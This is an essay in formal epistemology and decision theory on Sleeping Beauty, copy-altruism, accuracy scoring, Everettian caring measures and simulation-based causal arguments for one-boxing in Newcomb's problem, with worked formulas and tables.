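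We can measure w, the weight on copies, with a one-sided choice like Wei Dai's, which doesn't involve a coin. Suppose only one copy can give up 1 so that the other receives b. She does so when wb > 1, so we can find w from the smallest b for which she agrees.

If we measure w and know that she pays up to 2/3 for the coupon, we can work out her credence in tails, provided she has one and cares about her copies in the total form.

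| Weight on copies | Credence in tails if she reasons causally | Credence in tails if she reasons evidentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the agent is an altruist, we also need to know her decision theory. We can learn it from Conitzer's three-day game, because the game doesn't involve a coin. When she can't randomise and all the money goes into one account, she presses Right if she reasons causally and Left if she reasons evidentially.

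We still wouldn't know whether she cared about the total or the average, because both lead to the same trades when the number of copies is fixed. But on Sunday we could offer her another choice that involves no uncertainty, between waking once and getting three chocolates, and waking twice and getting two each time. She would choose to wake twice if she wanted the largest total, and once if she wanted the largest average.

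We can separate a copy-altruist's values from her credences if her values stay the same throughout the tests. But Beauty may want different things on Sunday and on waking. People in the incubator can't make a choice on Sunday, but we could ask one of them whether she wants us to create another copy.

The tests are less useful for a selfish agent. Physically and psychologically selfish copies both refuse every trade that would cost them anything, so w is 0 for both. Yet in Armstrong's theory one pays up to 2/3 for the coupon and the other up to 1/2. They differ in how much they care about the world where only Snow White exists, and a trade between two copies in another world can't show that. The refusal to trade therefore fits both the
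explanation a critic can give, that the two prices come from credences of 2/3 and 1/2, and the one Armstrong can give, that they come from two kinds of selfishness.

### One prize for each world

We could also change the number of prizes, so that on tails the machine sells a coupon to only one of the two copies, chosen at random. Each copy states the highest price she would pay. A selfish thirder still gives tails a credence of 2/3, but she has only a 1/2 chance of getting the coupon on tails. She is indifferent when 2/3 × 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/3 × x, so her price is 1/2. A total altruist who uses the coin's ordinary probability counts one coupon in each world, so her price is also 1/2.

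| Agent | A coupon for every copy | One coupon in each world |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish thirder | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total altruist using the coin's probability | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Selfish halfer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average altruist using the coin's probability | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The new rule lowers everyone's price, not just the price paid by altruists, who count other copies' coupons. Agents who agreed on a price before still agree. The test can expose double counting, because an evidential thirder who cares about the total lowers her price from 4/5 to 2/3 and still pays more than anyone in the table. But it can't show whether someone who pays 2/3 and then 1/2 is a selfish thirder or a total altruist.

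### Beliefs with nothing at stake

If bets can't settle the matter, we might ask Beauty what she believes about a coin that nobody will bet on. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a post critical of thirders, assumes that the two sides can agree on every bet and still disagree about the coin. Its author says he can easily translate a thirder's language into his own, and that the two of them will accept the same bets under any betting scheme, other things being equal. He accepts that, on average, the coin landed tails in two-thirds of awakenings, but denies that waking up in this experiment makes tails more likely than heads.

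If Beauty answered honestly, we would learn which number she accepts, but not whether she and her critic disagree about the coin or use "probability" for different things. We could pay her for accuracy to find out how seriously she meant her answer, but she would then have a stake in it and would again have to decide whether to count the payments to her copy.

Armstrong has doubted that it always makes sense to ask which copy you will be. In *Duplication versus probability*, he imagines you at the bottom of a hole with a lever. Pulling it will result in two copies of you, one at the top and one still at the bottom, and both will remember wondering where they would end up. You know all this in advance, so he sees nothing for you to be uncertain about. He points out that if both copies close their eyes for ten seconds after you pull the lever, they still have identical thoughts, including "Am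 I at the top or at the bottom?"

A commenter on the post replied that nobody had said certain duplication was exactly the same as probability. He thought the two were still somewhat alike, and saw nothing in the example to change anyone's mind. Armstrong is more convincing about the time before the lever is pulled. Once there are two copies with their eyes closed, each is in one place and doesn't know which, and if we gave them the button from the two rooms, a selfish copy would want to find out.

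### Total and average error

Credences can be compared by their accuracy, without involving money. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, score a credence by its squared error, as Briggs later did. They square the error because scoring by the plain distance from the truth would reward exaggeration. Under that score, a forecaster who thought rain was 80 per cent likely would expect to do best by claiming certainty.

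If h is Beauty's credence in heads at every waking, the expected total error is again lowest at h = 1/3 and the expected average error at h = 1/2. Kierland and Monton give the figures for both credences.

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Briggs ties the choice between total and average error to decision theory, but Kierland and Monton tie it to which of her opinions Sleeping Beauty wants to be accurate. If she wants all her opinions taken together to be accurate, she should add the errors. If she cares only about her current opinion, they think she should average the errors, because she doesn't know which waking this is. They consider both aims permissible for her.

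Partial concern gives answers in between. If Beauty counts her own error fully and the other waking's error with weight w, her best credence in heads is 1/(2 + w), which is 1/2 when w is 0, 2/5 when w is 1/2 and 1/3 when w is 1. Her credence in tails always equals the price that an evidential halfer with the same w would pay for the coupon, so the choice between the sum and the average arises again even without money at stake.

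Kierland and Monton think Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 if tails creates a duplicate of her instead of waking her twice. The other copy's errors are then somebody else's, and they don't think a person should make her own beliefs less accurate to improve other people's. They add that if each copy suffered pain in proportion to her error, a utilitarian Beauty would have an ethical reason on Sunday to choose a credence of 1/3. In their view, this is an ordinary conflict between ethical aims and the aim of believing accurately.

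They also think a thirder's reasoning about duplicates leads to absurd results. Suppose someone gives even a tiny probability to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicate worlds every second. If she favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of duplicates, she must eventually become almost certain that this one is true.

That is a serious problem for thirders, but the argument from selfish accuracy is weaker. On tails, both copies have an error of h², so it makes no difference how Beauty divides her credence between them. The answer is 1/2 only because Kierland and Monton give tails a weight of 1/2. A thirder who cares only about her own accuracy will give tails a weight of 2/3, so her expected error is 1/3 × (1 − h)² + 2/3 × h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. If Beauty minimizes her own expected error, she therefore ends up with whichever credence she used to calculate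 it.

The result of averaging also depends on what we average over. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*, a 2025 post, compares ways of combining errors when the experiment is repeated. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, for example, Beauty wakes three times, once after heads. If we average over all the wakings in a world with two experiments, heads wakings get a combined weight of 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, so the best credence in heads is 5/12 rather than 1/2. It approaches 1/3 as the number of experiments grows. If we average within each experiment first, it stays at 1/2. Average altruists who include outsiders have a similar problem, since their price for the coupon also moves towards a thirder's as the population grows.

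*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, a paper in *Synthese*, disputes the link between averages and 1/2. It argues that a credence of 1/2 is dominated even in terms of average accuracy, and that 1/3 is not. In the usual sense, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Neither credence dominates the other in a simple comparison of heads and tails, because the halfer's error is smaller on heads (1/4 against 4/9) and the thirder's is smaller on tails (1/9 against 1/4). The argument therefore requires a more specialised dominance principle, which a halfer can question instead of giving up average accuracy as the measure.

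### Greaves's caring measure

Philosophers of physics have had a similar dispute about Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, a measurement with two possible results produces both, on separate branches of the world, and the observer has a successor on each. The theory assigns each branch a weight, which physicists ordinarily treat as the probability of that result. But an observer who knows that both results will happen seems to have nothing to be uncertain about.

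In 2004, the philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed that the observer could treat the weights as a "caring measure", a measure of how much she should care about each successor. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and a ticket pays 1 on the heavier branch. Both successors bear the cost x, so buying is worth 0.9(1 − x) − 0.1x = 0.9 − x, and she pays up to 0.9. Someone who thought there was only one future, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, would pay the same.

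The proposal shows that concern can take the place of probability in a decision, at least for someone planning ahead, but it doesn't determine how much the coupon is worth. Greaves's weights add up to 1 because they divide one person's concern among her successors. If Beauty on Sunday divides her concern for the tails world between its two wakings in this way, she wants her waking selves to pay up to 1/2 for the coupon. If she instead gives each waking as much concern as she would give a single one, she wants them to pay up to 2/3.

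One objection to the caring measure is that nothing seems to require people to care about their successors in proportion to the quantum weights. The philosopher David Albert imagined someone who cares more about his successors on branches where he is fatter, because there is more of him there. This is a silly way to care, but a defender of the caring measure has to explain why it is irrational. By contrast, we don't usually think someone needs a special reason to match her credences to chances she knows.

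Another objection is that if the weights only measure how much to care about one's successors, it is unclear why observed frequencies should support quantum mechanics. Physicists believe the theory because those frequencies match the probabilities it predicts. Greaves later answered that an observer can learn from a result by using branch weights much as she would use chances. That may be right, but the weights then guide belief as well as concern, so this answer does not show that concern can replace probability altogether.

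The physicist Lev Vaidman pointed out that after the measurement, but before she looks at the result, the observer can be unsure which branch she is on, even if there was nothing she didn't know beforehand. People in the incubator are always in this position, and they never had the earlier point of view from which Greaves's observer divides her concern.

### Armstrong's later view

Dutch books fail to decide between SIA and SSA, and in his 2017 paper Armstrong took this as one of the strongest signs that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, and now thinks that anthropic probabilities do have correct answers but that people have been treating several questions as one.

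He imagines an experiment that is equally likely to create a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with ω copies. Each copy then sees a long sequence of random bits, the universe ends, and the experiment starts again. As with the repeated incubator, counting copies gives SIA's answer and counting universes gives SSA's.

We could also count only universes in which somebody has seen exactly what you have seen. This corresponds to Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, under which you update on everything you have observed without asking which observer you are. Suppose ω is 2. Before anyone sees a bit, half of these universes are large. After one bit, a small universe has a 1/2 chance of containing your observation and a large one has a 3/4 chance, so 3/5 of the remaining universes are large. After two bits the fraction is 7/11, and it keeps rising towards 2/3. Armstrong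 considers this a defect, because the bits carry no information about the size of the universe and you can predict how they will change your answer.

In his view, decision theory identifies the question an agent needs to answer. A total altruist does best by working out where most of the copies are, and an average altruist by working out which universe is real. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, describes the choice in terms of being right. Wanting most of your copies to be right leads to SIA, while wanting your copies to be right in most universes leads to SSA.

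This concedes a lot to thirders and halfers, since both can now have true beliefs. It also makes the original claim about values more modest, because values now select a probability instead of replacing it. One reader asked what he should say if he only wanted to be right himself, regardless of other copies. Neither of Armstrong's options answers his question, because one counts copies and the other counts universes, while he is asking only about himself.

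A commenter on the earlier post suggested that we could use memory to decide between SIA and SSA. If copying is physically possible, tiny copying events may be happening to us all the time, and the world we remember looks stable. In a more definite version of the suggestion, every copy repeatedly tosses her own coin and splits in two whenever it lands tails. After many rounds, most of the copies will remember that about two-thirds of their tosses landed tails, as a thirder would expect. But a halfer can object that talking about "most of the copies" already means counting people in the thirder's way.

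Armstrong has also argued that anthropic updates are normal when there are no duplicates. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair, to land heads three times in four, or to land tails three times in four. Someone tosses it and covers it, you eat a cake, and then you see that the coin landed tails. You should now assign probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 to the three kinds of coin, and expect tails on the next toss with probability 7/12. You then learn that the cake would have been poisoned if the coin had landed heads, so you could never have seen heads. Armstrong thinks these probabilities stay the same, because if we ran the experiment many times, about 7/12 of the survivors would see tails on the next toss. He says the same about someone whom a machine creates only if the coin lands tails.

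The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks your existence can never be evidence. It works because each run leaves at most one survivor, so counting survivors gives the same result as counting runs with a survivor. Suppose instead that the same coin creates one person on heads and two on tails, and that whoever is created doesn't see how it landed. The next toss lands tails in half of all runs, but 19/36 of the people who are there to see it see tails, because coins that favour tails create more people.

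## Simulated copies and what a selfish causal reasoner does

Some causal reasoners use self-locating credences to answer Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner normally takes both boxes, because the prediction comes before her choice. But if she might be a simulated copy that the predictor is running to find out what the original will do, her choice may come before the prediction and help to cause it. Taking only the opaque box could then be right on causal grounds, and the same reasoning might lead her to cooperate with distant copies of herself. The argument doesn't work for every causal reasoner, though, because the original receives the million, not the simulation.

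### How a prediction can involve a copy

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls the problem of predicting your choice of boxes "you-complete", meaning that solving it reliably would require a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you. As you think about the boxes, you can't rule out being that simulation. If you are, your decision affects the predictor in an ordinary causal way.

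*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, gives a reason to expect accurate predictors to simulate people. If the predictor couldn't predict some process in the agent's mind, she could base her choice on that process and outwit the predictor. Even someone who tries to pick "at random" draws on so much of her brain's internal state that a reliable predictor would have to simulate most of it.

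The student explains in the comments that the predictor first scans the agent and runs a simulation in which she seems to face the two boxes. The predictor then fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on what the simulated agent chooses. The real agent faces the boxes only after this, so her choice doesn't affect the prediction and nothing acts backwards in time. But neither agent knows which of the two she is. A commenter compares this with knowing from family stories that you descend from a famous person, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

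Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, restricts the argument to nearly perfect predictors. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes when facing less accurate predictors that use statistical patterns and simulate nobody. But he thinks a predictor can be nearly perfect only if it simulates the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell its experience from a real person's. Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box.

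### Newcomb's problem with a weight on the original

Let p be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and let w be the weight that a simulation gives to the original's money. Suppose that the simulation ends once it has chosen, so it never receives any money itself. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the original's opaque box, whatever the original then does. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. A causal reasoner therefore takes one box when

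p × w × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000.

If the predictor is certain to run exactly one simulation, halfers and thirders agree that p is 1/2. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with full concern for the original, taking one box is better by $499,500. With no concern, taking both is better by $500. Taking one box becomes the better choice once w exceeds 0.001.

| Credence of being the simulation | Weight above which a causal reasoner takes one box |
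|---|---|
| 1/1001 | 1 |
| 1/11 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 |
| 10/11 | 0.0001 |

A purely selfish causal reasoner takes both boxes at all of these credences. Taking one box would lose her an expected (1 − p) × $1,000, which shrinks as p rises. She would be indifferent only if she were certain that she was the simulation. A concern for the original that only broke ties wouldn't change her choice unless she had that certainty, because otherwise there is no tie.

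The selfish case for taking both boxes is stronger if the simulation keeps running and can enjoy the contents of its simulated boxes. Taking both then gains the agent an extra $1,000 whichever copy she is, so at p = 1/2 she takes one box only if w is above 0.002.

An evidential reasoner doesn't need any concern for the original. She expects both copies to make the same choice, so the original will get $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. The difference is worth

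(1 − p) × 999,000 + p × w × 999,000

to her. This is positive for every w from 0 to 1, as long as she has some credence that she is the original. The possibility of being a simulation therefore brings a causal reasoner to the evidential verdict only if she already cares enough about the original.

With a less accurate predictor, p depends on whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin and is right 75 per cent of the time. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and copies her choice. Counting the original, there is one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails, as with the awakenings in Sleeping Beauty, so a halfer gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the simulation and a thirder gives herself 1/3. The halfer takes one box if w is above 0.003, and the thirder if it is above 0.002. Neither takes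 one box if she is purely selfish.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* extends the argument to counterfactual mugging, with $100 to pay and $1,000,000 to win. The predictor makes a prediction only if the coin lands heads, which is when it may have to pay out. An agent who is asked for $100 may then be the original on tails or the simulation on heads. If she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, as the student assumes, she pays when w is above 0.0001. She may now be in the world where her payment does some good, but the money still goes to someone else.

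The transparent version of Newcomb's problem separates the two decision theories more sharply. The agent can see the million in the box before she chooses. Suppose the predictor first shows a full box to a simulation of her, then fills the real one only if the simulation takes only that box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that uncertainty about which copy one is "seems to do the trick unambiguously".

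That is true for an evidential reasoner. If she takes both boxes after seeing a full one, she must be the simulation, because the original would be looking at an empty box. She would then gain nothing herself, whereas if she takes one box, she may be the original and get a million dollars. A selfish causal reasoner still takes both. She reasons that if she is the original, the million is already there and she can have another $1,000, and if she is the simulation, she gets nothing either way.

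### Two readings of "I want the money"

The student's argument assumes that an agent who knew she was a simulation would do what was best for her real counterpart rather than for her simulated self. The student isn't sure this is reasonable and says the argument could fail here, but adds that you would want to build such an agent this way.

Because the simulation copies the agent's state of mind, both think "I want the money". The thought could mean that the money should go to the instance having the thought. A simulation with this preference can't get any money for itself, so its w is 0. The thought could also mean that the money should go to a particular person in the outside world. A simulation with that preference wants the original to be rich, so its w is 1 and it takes one box.

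On the second reading, the two copies agree about which outcomes are better, so they are not indexically selfish, even though each would say it cares only about itself. They resemble Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty, who cares about one particular body. If a copy is simulated, the body it cares about is outside the simulation, about to open a box.

It isn't obvious which preference a simulation would inherit. If the agent's goal contains a description that only the original fits, such as the owner of a certain bank account, the simulation will act for the original. If the goal refers to whoever is pursuing it, the simulation will act for itself. People have never had to distinguish these goals, because the person who wants the money has always been the person who would receive it.

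We could find out by telling the simulation that it is a simulation. Suppose it can continue for another year, and it must choose between spending that year in comfort and giving the original $1,000,000. If it would never give up any comfort for the original, it was selfish in the first sense. If it readily gives up the year of comfort, it wanted the money for the original.

Many of the reasons people want money would favour the second answer. A simulated mother who wants to pay for her children's education remembers children who live outside the simulation, and she can help them only by making the original rich. She would take one box, though she might describe her motive as wanting the money. Pleasure and pain are different, because they belong to whoever feels them. Dr. Evil could surrender out of pure selfishness because the torture would happen to the duplicate who refused, but Newcomb's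 predictor doesn't threaten the simulation.

Some defences of the simulation argument make this problem worse. One commenter on the student's post says we need not treat the real and simulated choices as entangled. If we regard the two agents as different people making separate decisions, causal decision theory works normally and recommends one box. This answers the worry about backward causation, but a selfish person has no reason to give up even a small chance of $1,000 to make a different person rich.

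Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem raise the same question. He requires that a participant's utility depend only on the money obtained, and that she not care what any other participant receives. His conclusion that the simulation should take one box fits these conditions if the simulation counts the real participant's money as its own. If it regards the real participant as somebody else, the conditions prevent it from caring about her money, which his conclusion requires it to do.

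If an egoist knew in advance that a predictor was going to scan her, she would have a good reason to give her simulation some concern for the original. Even a causal reasoner could see that this would cause the predictor to fill her box. She could also resolve to take one box, if she could keep the resolution. But someone who first hears about the experiment after the scan can't do either. Her simulation can't rely on an earlier resolution, because it has only the original's memories from before the scan, and the original had made no resolution by then.

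### One utility function for every copy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the simulation argument works in general. Newcomb's predictor may copy the agent's choice exactly, but other people and machines may respond to her in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues look for reasonable self-locating beliefs that would let a causal reasoner follow the ex ante optimal policy in all such cases.

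In the paper's model, the agent chooses a policy, which gives a probability to each available act. "Dependants" then act in some order until the problem ends. A dependant may be the agent herself, a predictor or a twin, and a dependence function specifies how its behaviour varies with the agent's policy. For an exact copy, the function returns the same policy. A single utility function assigns a value to the final outcome.

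Some dependants behave exactly as if they had run a certain number of simulations of the agent and applied a rule to the results. The agent can then divide her credence among those simulations and herself as a thirder would. For dependants that don't fit this pattern, the paper introduces Generalised Generalised Thirding, which doesn't require any simulations. It gives each dependant a weight that reflects how its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and specifies what the agent's act would amount to if she were that dependant.

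The main result applies when every dependence function is differentiable, so that small changes in the agent's policy have smooth effects. A causal reasoner with these beliefs can stick to a policy if and only if the rate of change of ex ante expected utility is zero or negative as she begins to shift towards any act. As in Piccione and Rubinstein's narrower theorem, every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, but worse policies may meet it too.

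The result can fail if a dependant's behaviour can change abruptly. In some such problems, no suitable self-locating beliefs support the best policy. Suitable beliefs must give some credence to being each exact copy who might exist, and none to situations that can't arise. The result also requires that the dependants can randomise independently of one another.

All of this assumes that the agent's concern for the original doesn't depend on who she is. When she supposes that she is a simulation, she still evaluates her act by the same final outcome and utility function, so w is always 1 in the notation used here. The appendices cover agents with different observations and different sets of acts, but not dependants with their own preferences. The theorem is therefore about copies who share a goal, and it doesn't show that self-locating uncertainty can make indexically selfish copies cooperate.

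This matters for the paper's own version of the twins under arrest, Dorothea and Theodora, who are each "self-interested". Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, and she decides twice. If she testifies on either occasion, it counts against Dorothea. If Dorothea stays silent with probability q, Theodora stays silent at each awakening with probability

F(q) = 1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³.

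Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Two awakenings make six simulations and there is one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

If she is the real Dorothea, staying silent costs her 2. If she is a simulation, it makes Theodora more likely to stay silent both times, which is worth 3 to the real Dorothea. Her causal gain from silence is

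6/7 × 4F(q)q(1 − q) − 1/7 × 2.

There are three policies she can stick to: always testifying, staying silent with a probability of about 0.36, and staying silent with a probability of about 0.88. The 0.88 policy is the best of all policies ex ante, and the 0.36 policy is the worst.

A simulation of Dorothea doesn't serve a prison sentence, so when it stays silent, it does so for the sake of the real Dorothea. "Self-interested" therefore means only that Dorothea doesn't care about Theodora. If we multiply the first term by w, a purely selfish Dorothea (w = 0) always testifies. The two policies that involve some silence disappear once w falls below about 0.57, so slight concern for the original isn't enough here. It was enough in Newcomb's problem because the original stood to gain a thousand times as much as she risked.

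Running more simulations doesn't necessarily reduce how much an agent must care about its copies to one-box. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs N simulations and bases its prediction on one of them, chosen at random. The agent's chance of being simulated rises to N/(N + 1), but each simulation then has only a 1/N chance of determining the prediction. These changes offset each other, so w must still be above 0.001.

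Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody literally simulated her, on the grounds that anything certain to act as she does should count as a copy. This is hard to combine with the first kind of selfishness, because if a selfish agent turns out to be a calculation that feels and owns nothing, she has no interests to promote.

### Rewards inside and outside the simulation

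Now suppose the agent can do a favour for a distant partner at a cost of c to herself. The partner simulates her before deciding whether to reciprocate, and provides a benefit worth b to the original if the simulation does the favour. The simulated favour costs nobody anything. By the same reasoning as before, a causal agent does the favour when

p × w × b > (1 − p) × c.

If p is 1/2, c is 10 and b is 30, she needs a w above 1/3 to accept. If p is 1/4, she gains nothing by accepting, even if she cares fully about the original. A selfish causal agent refuses no matter how large b is, just as she testified against her own copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

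An agent with an impersonal goal doesn't need to care about the original as a person. Suppose both copies want money for a cause, and b is the amount the cause gains from a favour and c the amount it loses. The simulation values the benefit because the cause will receive it, so the agent does the favour when pb > (1 − p)c. A selfish evidential agent does it whenever b > c, because she expects that if she is the original, she will both lose c and gain b.

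The partner could instead reward the simulation. Suppose the simulation keeps running after it has done the favour and enjoys something worth r to it. A selfish causal agent then does the favour when

p × r > (1 − p) × c.

When p = 1/2, r has to be greater than c. If the simulated favour also feels costly, by the same amount c, the condition becomes pr > c, so r has to be greater than 2c when p = 1/2. Neither condition requires the agent to care about any other copy, because she may be the one who gets the reward, much as Dr. Evil may be the one who gets tortured.

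| Agent | Benefit b to the original | Reward r inside the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish causal | never does the favour | does it if pr > (1 − p)c |
| Causal, with weight w on the original | does it if pwb > (1 − p)c | does it if pr > (1 − p)c |
| Causal, raising money for an outside cause | does it if pb > (1 − p)c | never does the favour |
| Selfish evidential | does it if b > c | does it if pr > (1 − p)c |

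The selfish agent responds to offers of simulated comfort, because money in the outside world is no use to a simulation that cares only about itself. The fundraiser responds to offers of outside money, since its cause is in the outside world and simulated comfort doesn't help it.

Running more simulations does help when the reward is given inside the simulation. If the partner runs N simulations and rewards each copy that does the favour, p is N/(N + 1) and the condition for a selfish agent becomes Nr > c. A small reward can then be enough if N is large, because the agent is very likely to be one of the copies that receive it. However, the partner has to run the simulations long enough to deliver the rewards, and the agent has to believe that it will.

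She may well doubt that the partner would pay a simulation. Once the simulation has chosen, the partner has the information it wanted and gains nothing by paying unless it has bound itself to do so. In the student's account of Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent makes her choice, finds the boxes "full of static or something", and ceases to exist. A selfish agent who expects this treatment has an r of 0 and no reason to do the favour.

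A partner who didn't know what a causal agent cared about could offer both kinds of payment. She would then do the favour when

p × (r + wb) > (1 − p) × c.

If p is 1/2, the cost is 10 and the outside benefit is 30, an agent whose w is 1/10 counts the outside benefit as 3, so she needs a reward of more than 7 inside the simulation.
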